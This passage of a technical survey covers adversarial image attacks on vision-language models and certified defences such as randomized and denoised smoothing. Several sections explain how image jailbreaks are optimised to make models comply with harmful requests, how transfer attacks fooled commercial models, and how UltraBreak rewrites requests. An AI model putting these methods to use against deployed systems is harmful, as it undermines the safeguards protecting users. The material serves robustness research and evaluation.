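They also tested transfer between two of the models. Suffixes built on Llama-3.2-1B, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. When suffixes were transferred from Llama to Qwen, a larger push again went with more success. Too few attacks succeeded from Qwen to Llama for the regression to show a clear effect. Both are small open models, so the experiment gives little indication of how often suffixes would transfer to today's large commercial ones.

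## Image attacks on models that read both images and text

Most vision-language chatbots join an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, to an existing language model. Pixel values are practically continuous, so gradient steps that fail on text work on the image, and the attacker can leave the text unchanged.

### How image features reach the language model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write such a model as three functions applied in turn:

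$$y = L\big(M(f(I)),\, T\big).$$

The encoder $f$ turns the image $I$ into a feature vector for each patch. The projector $M$ converts these features into vectors of the kind the language model $L$ uses for tokens. The language model then generates the reply $y$ from these vectors and the text prompt $T$. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds of projector. The open model LLaVA uses a small feed-forward network that converts each patch's features separately. BLIP-2 uses a module called a Q-Former, in which a set of learned queries gathers information from the patches through attention.

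An encoder with 14-pixel patches turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 feature vectors. After projection, these vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so the attacker has some of the freedom that Ciosek and colleagues had when they attacked token vectors directly. But the attacker is still limited to vectors that the encoder and projector can produce from real pixels.

### Matching the features of a target image

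One construction attacks only the encoder. It often uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder or a variant of it, which makes it an obvious surrogate. The attacker picks a target image $x_{\text{tar}}$, say a boat, and alters a photograph $x$ of a dog to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{tar}})\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}.$$

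If the attack works, the model describes a boat although a person still sees a dog. The attacker can match the CLIP vector of a written description instead of an image, but matching an image worked better in tests of AttackVLM, an early attack of this type. A single target image shows only one version of a boat, so *SGHA-Attack* generates several pictures from the description and matches a weighted mixture of them.

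An attack on a surrogate encoder transfers only if it also changes the features in the target's encoder, and that change survives the projector and language model and alters the reply. To measure how much the important patches overlap between models, Zhang and colleagues took the 20% most important to LLaVA and the 20% most important to CLIP ViT-L/14, then divided the number in both sets by the number in either, which gave 0.112. Two random sets of that size would give about $0.04/0.36 = 0.111$, so the overlap was no better than chance, even though LLaVA's own encoder is a CLIP model.

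Using the patches that CLIP connects most strongly with a caption of the image instead raised the overlap with LLaVA to 0.223. The attack concentrates its changes on these patches. It limits the average change per pixel, so some pixels can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that apply the same limit to every pixel.

### Optimising pixels for a chosen text

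The other construction runs the whole model and adjusts the image until the model produces a chosen text. For prompts $q_n$, target replies $y_n$ and a set of surrogate models $\mathcal{M}$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_n \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_m(y_n \mid q_n, x).$$

This is GCG's token-forcing loss with an image in place of the suffix. The targets can be harmless, such as a fixed sentence to be given in answer to every question. Summing the loss over prompts optimises one image to work with many requests, and summing it over models is the ensemble method used to improve transfer. Each step backpropagates through the language model, the projector and the encoder. This takes more computation than attacking an encoder alone, but the attacker can aim at any text, including agreement to a request the model would normally refuse.

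### The local-crop attack of March 2025

Matching whole images barely worked on commercial models. AttackVLM succeeded on at most 2% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 in tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their own attack adds random crops and several encoders. At each of 300 steps, it cuts out a random region covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts its pixels to increase

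$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(f_j(\text{crop of } x+\delta),\; f_j(\text{crop of } x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

The surrogates $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are three CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. No pixel value may change by more than 16/255.

Each crop has to resemble the target on its own, so the attack can't rely on one exact arrangement of pixels across the whole image. Matching without crops produced the greatest similarity on the surrogates but transferred worst, a pattern also seen in long attacks on a single image classifier. Cropping the altered image was essential, but cropping the target made little difference.

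To judge an attack, Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target with several keywords and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered image. These are the results for 100 images:

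| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | At least half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, since the judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". In a larger test with 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at that threshold, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. The rates on Claude 3.5 at the same thresholds were 19.4%, 5.5% and 1.7%. Chance similarity can't explain much of the result on GPT-4o, since AttackVLM scored close to zero with the same judge. But "over 90%" means that the model usually described something related to the target,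 and much less often described the target closely.

The rates also depend on the size of the change. With a limit of 8/255, they were 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. With a limit of 4/255, they were 26%, 11% and 1%.

Claude's rates may be lower because the three surrogates had more in common with the unpublished image encoders in GPT-4o and Gemini, and not because Claude had a better defence. Dropping the surrogate with 32-pixel patches reduced success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. Dropping the surrogate with 14-pixel patches reduced success to 66% on GPT-4o and 39% on Gemini. The reasoning models were no harder to fool than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because these models reason only in text and probably share their image-processing parts with the ordinary models.

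### The failed search for transferable image jailbreaks

An earlier large study of the other construction, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, reached almost the opposite result. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. They optimised each image for 50,000 steps to make the attacked model comply with harmful requests. The images were 512 by 512 pixels, with no limit on how far a pixel could change. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the replies were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful goal.

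Researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Each attack succeeded against the model it targeted in fewer than 500 steps, and the resulting image also worked with many different requests. The image had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

Optimising an image on several models at once didn't make it transfer to other models either. Each of three images optimised on eight models jailbroke all eight and none outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models also took no more steps than jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the optimiser too many options. A 20-token suffix has around $10^{100}$ possible values, while an image of this size has nearly $10^{1,900,000}$. The optimiser may therefore be able to jailbreak each of the eight models in an unrelated way, without finding a weakness they share.

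Transfer appeared only between models that were nearly copies of each other:

- **Extra training data.** Four models started from identical weights, and three of them trained on additional data. An image built on the first raised the judge's score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.
- **Further training.** An image built on a model after one pass through its training data still partly worked on slightly later versions. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% for an ordinary image.
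- **Many close relatives.** An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well on the target as on the attacked models.

The exception was a model trained differently from the others, with its projector trained alone before being trained together with the language model. No image transferred to it, even from eight closely related models. An attacker might have access to enough closely related models if a product is built on a public model, but probably not if the model is closed.

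### Changing what a model sees and overriding a refusal

The two findings are compatible because the attacks depend on different behaviour in the target. The local-crop attack only has to fool the image encoder. The language model then works as usual, receiving features that resemble those of a boat and describing a boat. Image encoders trained on large collections of captioned pictures are likely to represent boats in similar ways, because they all learn to match pictures of boats with the same words.

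The features of a jailbreak image must push the language model away from its learned refusal, even though the model can identify the request from the text. Ordinary training doesn't give two models a common visual signal for "comply with this request". The image can exploit the effects that unusual vectors happen to have on one particular language model through one particular projector.

The model with the separately trained projector provides some evidence for this. It used the same encoder as the attacked models, so an altered image produced the same features in all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, transfer between encoders was guaranteed, but the attack failed in the later parts of the model.

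The two studies are still not a controlled comparison of the two goals. Li and colleagues attacked commercial models, using crops and limiting the perturbation to 16/255, while Schaeffer and colleagues attacked open models without crops or a perturbation limit. The optimisation could explain some of the difference in results, and Schaeffer and colleagues say a different method might have found transferable jailbreaks.

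### Testing UltraBreak against its own controls

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, claim to have found a jailbreak that works across requests and models. Their attack, UltraBreak, optimises one image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and reuses it for every request and target model. To constrain the optimiser, UltraBreak randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image during optimisation and penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. The finished images contain letter-like shapes, which may help because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

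UltraBreak also replaces the loss on exact tokens. At each position $t$ of the reply, it averages the vectors $e_v$ of all tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and compares the result with a weighted average of the target's vectors from that position onwards:

$$\mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, e_v, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\mu_t,\; \textstyle\sum_{j \ge t} w_{tj}\, e_{y_j}\big)\Big).$$

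Suppose the target is the single word "dog", with vector $(1, 0)$, while "puppy" has vector $(0.9, 0.4)$ and "car" has $(-1, 0)$. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 10%, the usual loss is 2.3 whether the other 90% goes to "puppy" or "car". The new loss is 0.07 for "puppy" and 2 for "car", so the attack can lower it by making words close in meaning to the target more likely.

Niu and colleagues had earlier claimed that attacks transfer, but Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised them for not reporting success rates without an attack. Niu and colleagues used the refusal-phrase rule, and one model gave almost the same answer to their showcase request when no image was attached. Cui and colleagues do report success rates without an attack, and they use a classifier to check the reply for harmful content.

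UltraBreak also changes the text, however. It rewords each request to ask for steps and tells the model how to begin its answer. A further test used this wording without the image, which makes it possible to separate the two effects on four models that the attack was not built on. AdvBench and SafeBench are sets of harmful requests:

| Target model | AdvBench: no attack | AdvBench: wording only | AdvBench: wording and image | SafeBench: no attack | SafeBench: wording only | SafeBench: wording and image |
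|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, almost all of the gain came from the wording. On the other three models, adding the image raised the success rate by between 22 and 62 percentage points. This is good evidence that the attack transfers between open models that are not near copies, since GLM is from a different family than the surrogate. A better control would have kept the wording and attached an ordinary picture, because attaching any image might make a model less likely to refuse.

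The tests also support Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion about freedom. Without the random changes and the penalty on neighbouring pixels, the average success rate on these four models was 29.9% on AdvBench, little better than about 26% for the wording alone. Restoring both with the ordinary token loss raised it to 40.2%, and the complete method reached 57.6%.

Image attacks don't always need optimisation. FigStep, which writes each request into a picture as plain text, averaged 66.5% on SafeBench over five open models, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak. It scored higher than UltraBreak on two of the models, but it needs a new picture for every request.

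The evidence is much weaker for commercial models. UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These tests left out the most harmful requests. They also did not control for the wording, so the image may not have caused the increases. The percentages fit a set of about 50 requests, so successes on Claude 3 Haiku would have risen from three to eight.

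UltraBreak had no clear effect on larger models. The rate on GPT-5 was 26% with the attack and 24% without it, a difference of one request in 50. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 20% with the attack and 30% without it. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate being much smaller than the targets. In their tests on open models, attacks did generally transfer more easily with larger surrogates and smaller targets. Differences in safety training could also explain the results. They demonstrated transferable image jailbreaks on several open models of modest size, but not on the strongest commercial models they tested.

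### Adversarially fine-tuned encoders

The main empirical defence makes the image encoder less sensitive to small changes to the image. Adversarial training of a complete vision-language model would take too much compute, so researchers fine-tune only the CLIP encoder on attacked images and put it back into a model such as LLaVA, leaving the projector and language model unchanged.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, compare their method with two earlier ones. TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the names of their categories. This helps with classification, but category names contain too little information for tasks such as captioning. FARE uses no labels. It tries to give an attacked image the features that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the unaltered one:

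$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \big\|_2^2 \Big].$$

The maximum includes the case $\delta = 0$, so a low loss also keeps the features of unaltered images close to their original values. The language model can therefore still use them without retraining.

The new method, DAFT, combines this kind of loss with captions. It pulls each attacked image's features towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar caption belonging to another image in the batch. DAFT is meant to stop attacks designed to break the connection between picture and text, and a full caption describes that connection better than a category name does. Wang and colleagues report that, against attacks with a limit of 2/255, DAFT did better than the earlier methods on classification, captioning and questions about images. In one example,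 LLaVA was asked which ride was in the middle of an attacked picture. It answered "None" with its original encoder, "Bus" with FARE's and, correctly, "Ferris wheel" with DAFT's.

Robust encoders usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and FARE's training loss shows why. Suppose two pictures differ only in a faint detail, and a third lies within $\varepsilon$ of both. The new encoder has to give the third picture features close to those of each of the first two, which is possible only if it largely ignores the detail. The drop in accuracy depends on the encoder, the task and $\varepsilon$. For the ordinary classifier DeiT-S, adversarial training at 4/255 lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Fine-tuning CLIP on a fixed list of categories can do further damage by distorting its features for everything else. DAFT tries to limit this distortion by keeping the features close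 to the original encoder's.

The protection also covers only a small share of attacks. The local-crop attack allowed changes eight times as large as 2/255, and when limited to 4/255, it failed on about three quarters of images against GPT-4o. Robustness at 2/255 therefore matters mainly against attackers who have the model's weights. Jailbreak images of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues optimised have no limit on how much the pixels can change, and a request written into a picture as readable text doesn't depend on faint changes. Training with a larger $\varepsilon$ would protect against more of the attacks that limit the size of their changes, but the encoder would have to ignore more of the detail that people want the model to use.

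## Certifying images by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing provides certificates, unlike the empirical defences described so far. It makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. In 2019 Lécuyer and colleagues used it to train the first classifier with certificates for ImageNet photographs, and others soon proved larger certified radii for the same method.

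### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and add to every value in the image an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

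Suppose $f$ returns label A on noisy copies with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ still returns A after any change whose $\ell_2$ size is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. If $p_A$ rises to 0.99 and $p_B$ falls to 0.01, the radius becomes 1.16.

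The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and some copies may land where $f$ answers B. The only known fact about $f$ is that it labels a share $p_A$ of the original cloud A. Among all functions with this property, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In that worst case, A's share of the votes after the change is

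$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the first example, a change of size 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes, while a change of size 0.64 could reduce its share to half.

This argument works whatever $f$ is. The base classifier can be a transformer, a convolutional network or a commercial service that returns only labels. Methods that follow a set of inputs through a transformer have to bound the softmax and the products of vectors in every attention layer, whereas smoothing only counts outputs. (Text needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting or replacing words.)

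Favourable properties of $f$ beyond its vote shares don't increase the radius that the theorem certifies. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any change larger than $R$, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make $g$ change its answer. A larger radius therefore requires a more decisive vote, more noise or additional information about $f$.

Lécuyer and colleagues had derived their smaller radii from differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect a published result. The choice of proof still makes a large difference. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two versions of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with similar accuracy (81.1% and 81.6%). At a radius of 0.05, certified accuracy was 51.65% with the differential-privacy certificate, which used Laplace noise, and 75.75% with Gaussian smoothing.

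### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as A.
2. Classify a fresh set of $n$ copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, usually with $\alpha = 0.001$.
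4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$, which assumes that all the remaining votes go to one rival. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because the votes that picked A would tend to overstate its support. The bound is the value of $p_A$ at which a count this high or higher would have probability $\alpha$. If A gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 for a known probability of exactly 0.9. If A gets 90 of 100 votes, the bound is 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, provided rounding errors don't affect the result.

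Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, a ResNet-50 took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. Prediction also abstains when chance could explain the top label's lead over the runner-up, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image towards the edge of its certified radius, where the top label may lead only narrowly. A wrong label is still very unlikely there, but the system may often give no label.

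### The limit on the radius

Sampling also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that $p_A = 1$. When all $n$ votes go to A, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, that is 0.99993, and

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even if the base classifier always returns the same label and is therefore robust to every change. Increasing the number of noisy copies to a million raises this limit only to about 2.2.

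Certifying larger changes in practice therefore takes more noise, but noise also hides the image. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs with three levels of added noise. Using the best level for each radius, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with the least noise ($\sigma = 0.25$) and 44% with the most ($\sigma = 1$).

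The method also requires a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set this way would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates the resulting radii on held-out data. Guarantees from this kind of calibration normally assume that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, but an attacker's images may not.

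*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy copies with a formula. The method treats the network as linear around the image, derives an approximate distribution for the network's output under noise, and draws samples from that distribution, which takes little computation. This made certification nearly ten times faster per image, and sped it up much more on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

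Lin and colleagues argue that the certificates remain valid, but they compute their confidence bound from samples of the approximate distribution, not from the network's actual votes, so its validity depends on how closely that distribution matches the votes. The linear approximation assumes small noise, whereas noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical $\ell_2$ norm of about 194.

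### Removing the noise before classifying

Most pretrained classifiers were not trained on very noisy images, so their votes are spread across many labels. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 and certified only 4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of the unchanged classifier raised this to 33%.

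The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together are another base classifier. The denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added, not detect or undo the attack. When Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using surrogate classifiers, without access to the target classifier's gradients, they still certified 31% of images. They also obtained certificates for commercial image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and others.

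Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results by combining two existing models without further training. Their denoiser was a diffusion model. During training, such an image generator receives noisy images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $a_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, and learns to estimate the clean image $x$. Smoothing produces $x + \sigma\eta$ instead. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives exactly the form above if

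$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}.$$

The defence finds the step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image and runs the diffusion model once. The classifier then labels the result. With BEiT-large, a pretrained vision transformer, as the classifier, the defence certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%.

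Image generators normally repeat the denoising step many times, adding fresh noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that repeated denoising produced sharper images but introduced false details, sometimes turning the object into something else. A single step gave blurrier images that the classifier recognised more often. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that extra steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The fresh noise seems to cause the loss of accuracy, because a multi-step sampler that added none did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, although it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

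Pretrained transformers helped because they classified imperfectly denoised images more accurately. On CIFAR-10, with the same denoiser and a radius of 0.5, a vision transformer had a certified accuracy of 63.0% and a Wide-ResNet had 55.7%. Training both models on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 63.8%. The transformer had been pretrained on a much larger dataset, so its initial advantage may have come from the extra data rather than from attention.

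Accuracy also depended on the denoiser's training. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the same transformer classified 60.1% of denoised images correctly when the denoiser had trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% when the denoiser had trained on the usual wide range of levels.

### Results since 2022

Later methods adapt the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, leave out training images that the denoiser has turned into something else, since learning to call such an image by its original label would teach the classifier the wrong lesson. They update only about 1% of a ViT-B/16's parameters. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead search for the noise that produces the most misleading denoised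 image, and train the classifier on the result. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Base classifier | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | ResNet-50 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | BEiT-large | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues (2024) | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
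| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | BEiT-v2 base | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The 74% in the last row is the highest figure at a radius of 0.5, but it was measured on only 100 images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, so it is not clearly better than the 2022 result. Hedayatnia and colleagues improved on their baseline of 68%, which used the same classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. The larger gains since 2022 are at a radius of 2.0, where certified accuracy rose by about ten percentage points.

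Each figure in this table comes from the best noise level for that radius, so no single smoothed classifier achieves a whole row. With $\sigma = 0.25$, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0, because their 10,000 votes per image limit the radius to $3.2\,\sigma$, or 0.8. With $\sigma = 1$, they certified 29.5% at 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image. An attacker's change to the image could then also change the noise level. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. To ensure this, a first smoothed classifier picks the noise level and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius $R_\sigma$. A second smoothed classifier uses that noise level to classify the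 image and certifies the label within $R_c$. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chance of error is at most the sum of the two error probabilities.

The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing when classifying an image. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements in certified accuracy over earlier methods with variable noise of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75.

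### An ℓ2 radius in pixels

An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 sounds generous when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it has to cover the whole image. If an attacker changes all $d$ values by the same amount, each can change by at most $R/\sqrt{d}$. A 224 by 224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$, so

$$\frac{0.5}{388} \approx 0.0013 \approx \frac{0.33}{255}.$$

That is a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The same radius allows larger changes if they affect fewer values, such as 4/255 on 1,000 values or 127/255 on one. A certificate at this radius also rules out some effective attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.468 to fool an undefended ViT-B/16.

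The next table shows the $\ell_2$ radius needed to cover every change within a given $\ell_\infty$ limit on an image of this size, and the noise level that gives this radius when $p_A = 0.9$.

| Largest change to any value | Where the report has met this limit | $\ell_2$ radius needed | $\sigma$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Smallest step in an image file | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | Tests of robust CLIP encoders | 3.0 | 2.4 |
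| 4/255 | Adversarial training on ImageNet | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 16/255 | Transfer attacks on commercial models | 24.3 | 19.0 |

At a radius of 1.5, Jang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 1,000 images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of 100. That radius is slightly too small to cover a uniform change of 1/255. Certifying against larger changes requires impractical amounts of noise. For a change of 4/255, the noise in each pixel would need a standard deviation almost five times the difference between black and white.

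### Why other kinds of noise don't help

Gaussian noise suits the $\ell_2$ norm, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions might suit other norms equally well. Results published in 2020 largely ruled this out for $\ell_\infty$.

For Gaussian noise, the limit follows from the theorem that no radius larger than $R$ can be proved from the vote shares alone. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is a cube whose corners lie at $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the image, so the largest cube that fits inside the certified ball has $\varepsilon = R/\sqrt{d}$. A better analysis of the same votes could not enlarge this cube.

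Kumar and colleagues proved a similar limit for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across the image's $d$ values. If the noise level and vote shares stay fixed, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. They considered any noise distribution that guarantees robustness at an $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ for every base classifier, and showed that for 99% of the image's values the noise must satisfy

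$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] \;\ge\; C\, d\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two leading labels. The standard deviation of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Pixel values have a fixed range, so with enough pixels the noise overwhelms the image.

Higher resolution doesn't always make the per-pixel guarantee worse, because larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a 4 by 4 block. Averaging over the 16 pixels in each block divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so the classifier can tolerate four times the original $\sigma$. The $\ell_2$ radius and $\sqrt{d}$ both quadruple, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same.

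The theorems apply to methods that use only the base classifier's votes under noise. A method that uses more information about the network, such as a bound on its sensitivity, could do better.

### Certifying against patches with image strips

Gaussian smoothing gives almost no protection against a visible sticker. A 32 by 32 pixel patch contains 3,072 colour values, so it can change the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 55. Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing (2020) classifies many pieces of the image separately and takes a majority vote. A patch covers only a small part of the image and can affect only the pieces it touches.

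Salman, Jain and colleagues applied this method to transformers in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021). They keep one vertical strip of the image and mask everything else, then repeat this for every starting column, wrapping around at the right edge. An image 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips and therefore 224 votes.

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for label $c$. A square patch of side $m$ touches at most

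$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

strips of width $b$. The attacker can at worst take every one of those votes from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes per strip. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same if

$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta.$$

For a patch of side 32, about 2% of the image, and strips 19 pixels wide, $\Delta = 50$, so the lead must exceed 100. If the vote is 165 to 59, the worst possible patch changes it to 115 to 109, and the label stays the same. A vote of 160 to 60 is not enough, because the patch could produce a tie at 110. This certificate has no sampling error and covers any pixel values in the patch and any patch position. It doesn't cover a larger patch or two patches far apart.

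Vision transformers suit this method because they can process a strip without processing the masked area. A strip 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the image's 14 columns of tokens, so 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens contain part of it. Salman and colleagues add the position vectors before dropping the other tokens, so the remaining ones still carry their original positions, and accuracy hardly changes. A convolutional network normally processes the masked pixels too, and it needs several layers to connect the top of the strip with the bottom, while a transformer can do this in one layer of attention.

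These are the ImageNet results for strips 19 pixels wide:

| Base classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 s |

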